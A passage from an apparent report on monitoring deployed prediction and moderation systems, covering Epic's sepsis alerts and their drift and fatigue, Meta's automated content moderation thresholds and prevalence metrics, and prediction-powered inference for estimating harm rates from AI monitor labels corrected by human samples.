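The pandemic then changed who was in hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts in four health systems before and after each system's first COVID-19 case, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week starting | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
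|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fourth, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the patients who remained were sicker on average. The cancellations alone cannot explain the change, because even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share of patients with an alert would have risen only to 14%.

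This was drift in the inputs, and the raw number of alerts was slow to show it. In the week starting seven days after the first case, there were slightly fewer alerts than before, but the share of patients with an alert was already rising. The stability index that banks use would have been slow too. In the 21-day comparison, the share of patients with an alert more than doubled, yet the index, calculated by grouping patients into those with and without an alert, comes to about 0.10, the bottom of the usual amber range.

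Nurses at the University of Michigan reported that there were too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. The 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been no less accurate than the earlier ones. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. But even accurate alerts take up staff time, and many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, so that response may not suit patients with a virus.

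### Scores that depend on clinicians' own actions

An alert is most useful if it arrives before anyone suspects sepsis. To find out how often it did, Kamran and colleagues calculated the original model's accuracy three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. Each time they discarded more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUC | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
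| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before clinicians first acted as if they suspected it | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to assess possible sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. In the last row, the model's precision of 5% is about the share of all patients who had sepsis, so staff would have done as well by picking patients at random.

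Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suggests in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the health data the model relies on "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". The original model's inputs included antibiotics. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the doctor then gets an alert for a condition she already suspects.

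Part of the fall occurs because a patient's record contains less information early in the stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a fall of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, so dependence on clinicians' actions may account for less than half of the Epic model's drop. The reason makes little difference to a nurse who receives the alert. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also found that the median alert at two county emergency departments gave clinicians no lead time.

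Any indicator can go wrong like this if its inputs include what reviewers do. For example, if a chatbot company's monitor for emotional dependence uses whether staff have already opened a user's file, it will give high scores to the users staff are worried about. It will then appear excellent in an evaluation that treats the staff's conclusions as the truth. The company can check for this problem with the method used at Michigan, by discarding everything recorded after the first human action and measuring the monitor's performance again.

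Successful alerts can produce the opposite error, because a prediction looks wrong afterwards if the alert leads to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that this bias grows as the model does more good. A hospital could avoid it by withholding alerts for randomly selected patients and measuring accuracy on them, but withholding alerts becomes hard to defend once they are part of standard care.

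A model can also stay accurate while doing harm. If doctors gave up early on patients who a model predicted would die, more of those patients would die, making the predictions look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* concludes that AUC after deployment cannot by itself show whether a model should stay in use, and that low values like Michigan's might in principle reflect a benefit. Hospitals therefore also need to know what happened to patients.

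### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) says the first version's problems may have included its use of antibiotics as an input and its limited ability to generalise between hospitals. The new version combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Epic also switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

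The study covered 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, all of which had retrained the model locally. To compare them, the researchers set each system's threshold at the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Threshold | Precision, counting each patient once | Alerts to assess per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 35 |
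| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. The new version's AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers excluded scores generated after clinicians' first orders.

The thresholds differ so much that one hospital could not safely copy another's. A threshold of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to one of 37 at Emory. The model performed worse in the two hospital systems made up only of large referral centres, where patients have more complex illnesses. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* similarly reports that the first version performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

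The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour, when Epic advises against using scores if no blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold of 14 would catch only about 42% of all cases there.

The outcome also still depends on what clinicians do. Under the study's version of Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if someone ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an untreated case counts as no sepsis. If alerts prompted more of these orders, the model would look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version went live, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

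Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the second version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham without showing staff the scores. Among 198,494 encounters, they counted 5,832 cases of sepsis under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under a definition for public health surveillance and 2,366 under one based on federal quality reporting. The highest count was about two and a half times the lowest, even though sepsis is a physical illness with laboratory tests.

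At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases with a precision of 11%, and flagged 21% of all encounters. Precision did not exceed 50% at any threshold. Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy before clinicians recognised sepsis. But when they excluded scores from after the first lactate order, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, while another measure of accuracy rose. The new version probably relies less on clinicians' suspicion than the old one did, but it may still rely on it to some extent.

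They also cite a 2025 evaluation by Currey and Tarabichi in an emergency department, where the new version's AUC was 0.90 and the old one's was 0.77. The new version is better, but most of its alerts are still false. The ratio of false alerts to true ones depends on how researchers count them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. At a threshold of 25, counting each hospitalisation once gave 6 false alerts for each true one, and counting each prediction separately gave 24. The second figure is closer to what staff who receive the alerts experience during a shift.

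### Alert fatigue and attempts to reduce it

Clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts, according to earlier research that Ancker and colleagues cite in their study of primary care. The clinicians in that study typically received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. More than a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. For every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, clinicians became 10% less likely to accept a reminder.

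Other evidence on the cause is mixed. Ancker and colleagues note that an influential review found no relation between the number of alerts and the share overridden. In another study, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from ward monitoring, of which 30 reported negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. In some cases staff deliberately disabled the alarms.

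In the four-system study, a simulated rule that suppressed repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still false. When Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC by prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They think this happens because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early on, which silences the alerts that would have come at the right time. Allowing a new alert when the score rises well above its earlier level might avoid this, but they didn't test such a rule.

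Hospitals have also tried grouping alerts by severity, requiring a written reason for overriding a severe alert, and using software that learns which alerts each prescriber ignores. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of such measures, reports that each has proved feasible in single-site studies. The learning software seems risky, because it cannot easily distinguish a useless alert from a useful one that a tired doctor ignored.

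Sending alerts to someone with the time and authority to act on them looks more promising. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial in its emergency department in which both pharmacists and treating clinicians received Epic's sepsis alerts. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who had usual care. The results were published before Epic released the second version of the model, so the original was good enough to help there. Because the trial compared the whole arrangement with usual care, it cannot show how much the pharmacists contributed.

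*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of many alert systems, also found a benefit. Across 18 studies, introducing alerts was associated with a 19% lower risk of death. This is weaker evidence about Epic's model than the Cleveland trial, because the systems differed and hospitals often change other things when they introduce an alert. One before-and-after study of Epic's model found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis, but Dutta and colleagues warn that extra attention to sepsis may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. An alert that is usually wrong can still be useful overall if staff can check it quickly and a missed case may be fatal.

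### What an override rate measures

The model's precision at Michigan was 12%, so clinicians with perfect judgement would have overridden 88% of alerts, a rate well within the range often blamed on fatigue. If they had also dismissed alerts about patients who had already received timely antibiotics, as they reasonably might, they would have overridden 97%.

Inattention can produce the same override rate as careful review, so a dashboard that shows only override rates would show no difference between them. Suppose two wards each receive 100 alerts, of which 12 are true, and staff on each ward override 88. Staff on the first ward read every alert and override only the 88 false ones. Staff on the second are worn out and override alerts at random, so they miss about 11 of the 12 true cases.

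A better indicator is the share of true alerts that staff override, which is zero on the first ward and 88% on the second. To calculate it, someone has to establish which alerts were true, usually by reading a sample of records. The sample can be fairly small because staff have already sorted the alerts into accepted and overridden ones, and reviewers can concentrate on the overridden ones. Ancker and colleagues note that overrides are frequently justified but that some have led to medication errors and deaths.

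The number of overrides also depends on how a study defines them. In their study, a clinician accepted a reminder by clicking "accept" or opening the suggested orders, so one who read the reminder and acted on it an hour later would count as having overridden it. Interviews by Newton and colleagues suggest that timing causes many quick dismissals. Doctors open a chart for a specific purpose, and even a correct alert gets in the way at that moment. One doctor felt no fatigue from poor alerts because staff had stopped relying on them. A survey that found little fatigue could therefore mean that staff are ignoring the system altogether.

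The override rate can still be informative when it is higher or lower than the monitor's precision would justify. If 12 of every 100 alerts are true and staff override 95, they must be dismissing at least 7 true alerts, because only 88 are false. A very low override rate is also suspicious, since staff who accept nearly every alert from a monitor with 12% precision are probably not checking them.

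### What hospitals track after deployment

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a non-profit organisation, brought together leaders from several health systems to compare how they monitor AI. IHI's *AI Monitoring* divides the work into statistical performance, patient outcomes and user adoption. User adoption includes overrides, workarounds and differences in how teams use the same tool.

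One model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital met the usual standard for AUC. The oversight committee then asked how often its high-risk flags were correct, and learned that most were wrong.

Some organisations assign each model to a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist, who share responsibility for it. IHI recommends reviews on a fixed schedule, and thresholds that trigger a formal decision on whether to keep the tool. Most hospitals still rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, because no ready-made product tracks all of this continuously. IHI says the standard measures do not apply well to generative AI, which produces text rather than a score, and lists structured review by clinicians among the early options.

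IHI's list does not include near misses, which are errors that somebody catches before they cause harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from radiology in which a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for a patient, a senior colleague audits diagnoses, and safety officers monitor drift. A hospital could keep a running count of some near misses by recording each correction.

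Cases that a model fails to flag are harder to count than alerts that clinicians override. About 60% of the 1,709 sepsis patients whom Epic's model missed at Michigan still received antibiotics in time, according to Healthcare Innovation. That is roughly 1,000 near misses in less than a year, and none would appear in a log of overrides because the model issued no alert. To find them, a hospital has to check which of the patients who turned out to have sepsis the model missed.

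## Content moderation at Meta: dividing cases between automated action and human review

Meta lets software remove many posts on Facebook and Instagram before anyone at the company has read them, whereas Epic's sepsis model alerts a clinician, who decides what to do. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on the two services that quarter, and the company removed less than 1% of them. Software easily recognises some violations, such as spam. People make most of the decisions about bullying, veiled threats and other violations that depend on who is talking to whom.

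### Two thresholds and a queue

Platforms commonly divide the work using two thresholds. A classifier gives each post a score, here taken to be the probability that the post breaks a rule. Above the upper threshold, the system removes the post automatically. Between the two thresholds, the post joins a queue and a person decides. Below the lower threshold, nothing happens unless a user reports the post. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the upper part of this design, in which the software may remove a post when it is "near-certain" of a violation and ranks less certain cases for reviewers.

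The thresholds should depend on what each mistake costs. Suppose that reviewing a post costs $r$, wrongly removing one costs $c$, and leaving a violation up costs $m$, all in the same unit, and that reviewers always decide correctly. If a post has probability $p$ of breaking a rule, automatic removal has an expected cost of $(1-p)c$ and inaction has an expected cost of $pm$. Each is worth choosing only when it costs less than a review, which gives

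$$\text{upper threshold} = 1 - \frac{r}{c}, \qquad \text{lower threshold} = \frac{r}{m}$$

If a wrongful removal is 20 times as costly as a review, the upper threshold is 0.95. If a missed violation is five times as costly as a review, the lower one is 0.20. A more severe harm has a larger $m$, so its lower threshold falls and people see more of the doubtful cases. With these thresholds, a million posts might divide like this:

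| Score | Posts | Violating posts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 2,000 | 1,950 | The system removes the post |
| 0.20 to 0.95 | 10,000 | 3,000 | A person decides |
| Below 0.20 | 988,000 | 1,000 | Nothing, unless a user reports the post |

Suppose the company raises the upper threshold to 0.99, and 1,000 of the 2,000 posts above the old threshold, 955 of them violating, fall below the new one. Wrongful automatic removals drop from 50 to 5. If the 1,000 posts join the queue, reviewers have 10% more work and the violations stay up until someone reaches them. If the company leaves the posts alone until a user complains, reviewers have less to do, but the 955 violations stay up, some of them indefinitely.

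A better classifier can reduce false positives without missing more harmful content. Suppose a company replaces its classifier for images of child sexual abuse, and the new one flags 48% fewer images but catches and misses the same number of abusive ones. If the old classifier flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, the new one flags 520 to find the same 100. Precision, the share of flagged images that are abusive, roughly doubles from 10% to 19%.

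Meta's software can also take the milder step of demoting a post, which means showing it to fewer people. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) counts about 497,000 demotions for nudity or sexual activity in the European Union in the first half of 2025, all of them automated.

The order of the review queue matters because posts gather views while they wait. Meta (2024) ranks cases by severity, by how fast the content is spreading, and by how likely it is to break a rule, but does not state how these are weighted. A simple formula would multiply the three. A post with a 30% chance of violating a rule and 100,000 expected views would have 30,000 expected violating views, while one with a 90% chance and 500 expected views would have 450. If the two were equally severe, reviewers should read the first post first. But the second might be a threat against one person,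 and it would come first only if its severity score were much higher. A chatbot conversation usually has a single reader, so spread would do little to help rank conversations. The ranking would depend mainly on severity and likelihood, which are hard to score for flattery or dependence.

Meta also monitors its automated tools. Before launching a new tool, Meta runs it without letting it act, and reviewers check what it would have done. After launch, staff track how many actions the tool takes, how many users appeal and how often they win. If the numbers look abnormal, engineers may investigate, send a sample of recent decisions to human labellers, or retire the tool. Even mature systems need these checks. A bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

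### Prevalence: sampling what people saw

Meta's main indicator of harm is prevalence, the share of content views in which the content broke a rule. To estimate it, staff sample views, label the post behind each one, and calculate the share that showed a violation. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) explains that because the sample is drawn from views rather than posts, a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter it than a post seen once.

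Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) gives the example of a result between 0.18% and 0.20%, or 18 to 20 views of violating content in every 10,000, with 95% confidence. Simple random sampling would require about 730,000 labelled views to get a range that narrow. Meta reduces the uncertainty by sampling more heavily where violations are more likely, for instance in Groups if they are more common there than in the main feed, and then has to give each view sampled there less weight in the estimate. Meta finds too few examples of very rare violations to estimate a rate, so it publishes only an upper limit for them.

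A violation can reach viewers because detection misses it or comes late, because review takes too long, or because the reviewer decides wrongly. Prevalence captures all of these failures, unlike a count of removed posts. Suppose users post 10,000 violations a month and the company removes 60% of them, or 6,000. Removals would rise to 9,000 if detection improved to 90%, or if detection stayed at 60% and users posted 15,000 violations. But 1,000 violations would remain in the first case and 6,000 in the second.

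The number of moderation actions can also rise because the company removes more posts that break no rules. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* examines a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, so at least part of the increase probably came from wrongful removals. Appeals are not enough to measure how much, because many people never appeal.

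Another common figure is the proactive rate, the share of removed content that software found before a user reported it. For hate speech, the rate rose from 23.6% when Meta first published it to over 97% in 2021. But both numbers describe only content that Meta removed. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), Meta acknowledged that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

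Prevalence leaves out private messages on Messenger and Instagram, and it measures harm accurately only if harm is proportional to views. A mildly indecent photo that a million people scroll past counts a million times as much as a threat that only its target sees, once. Prevalence also counts only violations of Meta's current rules, so it falls when the company permits something it used to forbid, even if people see the same posts.

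### Moving the thresholds in January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would narrow its automated enforcement. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* quotes Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, as saying that scanning for all violations had "resulted in too many mistakes". Automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Meta would rely more on users to report less severe violations before it acted on them.

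According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two removals in ten may have been mistakes, leaving aside large spam attacks. It then switched off some error-prone systems, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. By the end of March it had halved mistakes in the United States, and by the summer it had cut them by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

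A falling number of mistakes can overstate how much moderation has improved. The digital rights group SMEX objected that a company makes fewer mistakes partly because it looks for fewer violations. EMARKETER reports that removals for hateful conduct on Facebook and Instagram fell 54%, from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later. If the error rate had stayed the same, the number of mistaken removals in that category would also have fallen by 54%.

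Precision avoids this problem because it is a share rather than a count. Reviewers estimate it by relabeling a sample of removed content, as Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes. The first global figures, for the third quarter of 2025, were above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram. By the end of June 2026 they averaged about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which means about one removal in eleven or twelve was still a mistake. The December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%, so precision has improved by between 1 and 12 percentage points if the measures cover similar content.

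Prevalence stayed roughly level in most categories. The main exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook:

| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
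| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta attributed a further rise in violent content in the second quarter of 2025 directly to its changes to reduce mistakes, which had loosened enforcement, and said it had taken steps to counter the rise. It is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the threefold rise since late 2024 came from the thresholds, because wars, detection tools and labelling standards also changed.

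A small absolute change in prevalence can also be a substantial relative one. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta called a small increase and attributed to a spike in sharing in March. Using the midpoint of each range, its share of views rose by about 15%. The rise is still modest given how much less Meta removed, which suggests that many of the earlier removals had prevented few views or were mistaken.

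The change had no control group. Meta could have kept the old thresholds for a random share of posts and compared them with the rest. It could also have asked newly trained reviewers to relabel an old sample, to separate real changes from changes in labelling.

In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, published in April 2025, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and publishing nothing about any prior human rights assessment. It asked Meta to examine whether less automated detection would have uneven effects around the world. Meta's later integrity reports don't address the complaint about haste. In them, Meta says more generally that it responds publicly to every Board recommendation and that, by the end of 2025, it had committed to implement, or explore the feasibility of,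 80% of the 326 it had answered.

A global average could easily hide the uneven effects that worried the Board. If prevalence doubled in a language that accounts for 1% of views, the global figure would rise by only about 1%, well within the published ranges.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. It does not require this for human decisions, as Davy points out, so the reports cannot show directly whether people or machines make more mistakes.

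The platforms' transparency reports for the second half of 2025 were the first to use a common template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the platforms' own figures, which are rounded here. Recall is the template's term for sensitivity.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
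| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99% | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube (user content) | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

Facebook's automated systems missed nearly half of the violations but were still about 100% accurate. YouTube's systems caught about one violation in 670 and were 99% accurate.

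The platforms clearly measured different things. If each calculated its three figures on one set of items, at most about 1% of Facebook's items were violations, compared with about 96% of TikTok's. Snapchat's figures cannot all come from one set, because its precision and sensitivity would put accuracy at about 89% or higher, more than it reported. TikTok (2025) had reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of the year, before the template, and the drop to 92% within months more likely reflects a new definition than a decline in quality. Social Media Today also reports that TikTok's software acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, the same figure TikTok gave for sensitivity. If those are the same statistic, TikTok's "missed" cases include violations that its reviewers caught.

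For the first half of 2025, Meta reported a simpler measure, the share of automated actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For Facebook posts, the share ranged from 5.9% to 24.7% depending on the language, with Slovenian the lowest and Maltese the highest. The overall share is lower, presumably because it also covers actions that Meta rarely reverses, such as closing fake accounts. Meta warns that some reversals do not correct errors and that some errors are never reversed.

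The same report allows a rough, indirect comparison between people and software, using removals of ordinary posts on Facebook in the EU:

| Type of violation | Posts removed | Automated share | Complaints | Restorations per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 389,000 | 27 |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 396,000 | 55 |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 197,000 | 12 |
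| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 312,000 | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 120,000 | 16 |

Software removed nearly all the spam and nudity, while people made most of the decisions about bullying and threats, where context matters more. Complaints about spam and nudity removals succeeded more often. Software may make more mistakes, or mistakes about nudity may be easier to prove, since a second reviewer who reads an ambiguous insult may share the first one's view. Restorations of spam also amounted to only about 1% of removals, compared with 4% for bullying, so spam has a higher error rate than bullying when restorations are divided by complaints, but a lower one when they are divided by removals.

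### Disagreement and workload among reviewers

Meta's prevalence figures are some of the best evidence that labels depend on who is labelling. The measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by roughly half in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta said that it only "appeared to increase" because the company had changed how it trains reviewers and organises their work. A fixed alert threshold on this indicator would have triggered a false alarm.

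Platforms reduce such errors by having several people label each case. Meta may give a sample to two reviewers and bring in a third if they disagree. Pinterest found that human review was often "unstable". Each item needed at least two independent reviewers, and someone else decided when they differed, which added cost and delay. Neither company's description gives a disagreement rate or a kappa.

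The Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, reviewed more than 1,400 cases in which a platform had refused to remove reported hate speech. It overturned 70% of those decisions, including 74% of Instagram's and 61% of Facebook's, according to Courthouse News. Platforms reversed their own decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints decided through their internal systems in the second half of 2025, as calculated in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. These rates show how often a second review of a contested case changes the outcome. They are far higher than the error rate for all decisions because people mostly contest decisions they believe are wrong.

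There is less evidence on workload. Facebook received about 2.25 million complaints about removed posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, or more than 12,000 a day. Staffing varies widely by language. Facebook and Instagram together listed 2,961 moderators who spoke Spanish, but only three who spoke Estonian, two Latvian and one Maltese, according to *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a review of the platforms' reports by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati.

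Languages with more moderators do not consistently have lower reversal rates for automated decisions. Maltese had the highest rate, but the rate was 20.6% for Spanish, which had nearly 3,000 moderators, and only 6.4% for Estonian. A low rate may mean that the software is accurate, or that few users complain and few reviewers are available to correct its mistakes. None of these figures measures how many cases one person decides in a day, which is the relevant measure for the fatigue that hospitals have found among clinicians.

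### Replacing reviewers with AI

Meta is reducing human review. In early 2025 it began using large language models to remove posts from the review queue when the models were highly confident that the posts were harmless. In effect, this raises the lower threshold and leaves reviewers with a smaller set of less certain cases. In December 2025 Meta announced that over the next few years it would shift to more advanced models and use less human review for cases that software can handle.

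Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and will let AI take the lead only where the model consistently does better than the existing system. Under this plan, people will continue to write the rules, evaluate the models and make the most complex decisions. They will also decide final appeals from users whose accounts Meta has disabled, and inform the police when the law requires it.

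In Meta's early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the AI caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and reduced the rate of mistakes by over 60%. Another system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. But Meta gives no sample sizes or starting error rates. The examples also involve scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, where a rule can be fairly specific, so they are weaker evidence about bullying or veiled threats.

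In March 2026 Meta said it was also using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The next report showed nudity and sexual activity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta attributed the drop to language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. That explanation may well be right. But if similar models both remove violations and label the samples used to measure prevalence, they may overlook the same posts, which would make measured prevalence fall further than actual prevalence.

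Checking the labelling model against people's judgement limits this risk. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system in which a language model labels a random sample of views each day. Its designers test the model on a gold set, a collection of examples with trusted labels. The gold set has to include recent posts that are hard for the model to label, or the test will miss new slang and new kinds of abuse. Human labels on part of each sample can also correct the automated count directly.

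## Prediction-powered risk monitoring: alarms from many automated labels and few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human labels to correct an automated count. A language model can label every conversation for a few cents each, but its errors may all be in the same direction. Human experts are more accurate but cost several dollars per case in fields such as medicine and law, according to Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*. Combining the two kinds of label gives a better estimate than either alone. An alarm based on that estimate must also account for repeated checks, because a company that checks an indicator every day will eventually see it cross any fixed threshold by chance.

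### Correcting the automated count

Suppose a monitor labels $N$ outputs and people label a random sample of $n$. For each output, $f$ is the monitor's label and $y$ the human label, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The corrected rate of harm is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the share of all outputs that the monitor flags. The second is the average difference between human and automated labels in the sample, which corrects the monitor's bias.

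For example, a monitor might flag 0.40% of 1,000,000 outputs. People read a random 5,000 of them, with these results:

| | Monitor flags | Monitor does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find harm | 17 | 1 | 18 |
| People find no harm | 3 | 4,979 | 4,982 |
| Total | 20 | 4,980 | 5,000 |

The monitor counted 20 harmful outputs where people counted 18, so it overstated the rate by 2 in 5,000, or 0.04 percentage points. The corrected rate is 0.36%.

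The human labels alone also give 0.36%, but their 95% margin of error is about 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.08 for the corrected rate. Their margin is wider because the human-only estimate depends on how many harmful outputs happened to be in the sample, while the corrected estimate depends mainly on the four cases where the monitor and the reviewers disagreed. If the sample had by chance contained 25 flagged outputs and 22 harmful ones, the human labels alone would have given 0.44%, and the corrected rate would have been 0.34%. Reaching a margin of 0.08 points without the monitor would take about 22,000 human labels.

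These margins rely on a normal approximation, which is rough when there are so few disagreements. The one missed case represents about 200 in the full million, but the true number could plausibly be between about 5 and 1,100. Merad and colleagues suggest at least 50 human labels per batch as a rule of thumb. That is far too few for a harm this rare, since 50 random outputs would include no harmful ones about 83% of the time.

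The gain also disappears if the monitor agrees poorly with people. Suppose the monitor still flagged 20 outputs and people still found 18 harmful, but only 2 outputs were in both groups. The 34 disagreements would widen the margin to 0.23 points, which is worse than ignoring the monitor. For a rare harm, the simple correction helps only when there are fewer disagreements than harmful cases. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the monitor's contribution by a weight that depends on how closely its labels follow the human ones. Here the weight would be about 0.1 and the margin would return to 0.17 points, almost the same as without the monitor.

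Savings in human labels have been smaller with real language models than in the example. Merad and colleagues tested the method on 568 conversations that experts had already labelled as safe or risky. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the automated judge, put the share of risky conversations at 65.5%, 13 percentage points above the experts' figure. Correcting the estimate with 100 expert labels removed this bias and made it as precise as an estimate from 143 to 157 expert labels alone. The best result came from dividing the conversations by subject, such as finance or programming, and taking more expert labels from subjects where the judge's verdicts varied more.

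*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The monitor in the example saves more than that because it misjudges 4 outputs in the sample, while the chatbot produced 18 harmful ones. A company may not have a monitor this accurate for flattery, particularly if it uses the same model as both chatbot and judge.

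### A bound that allows repeated checks

Suppose the true rate of harm is exactly at the alert threshold, and an alarm goes off whenever the whole 95% interval lies above it. Each check then has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. With a fresh sample every day, the chance of at least one false alarm is 53% after 30 days and over 99.9% after a year.

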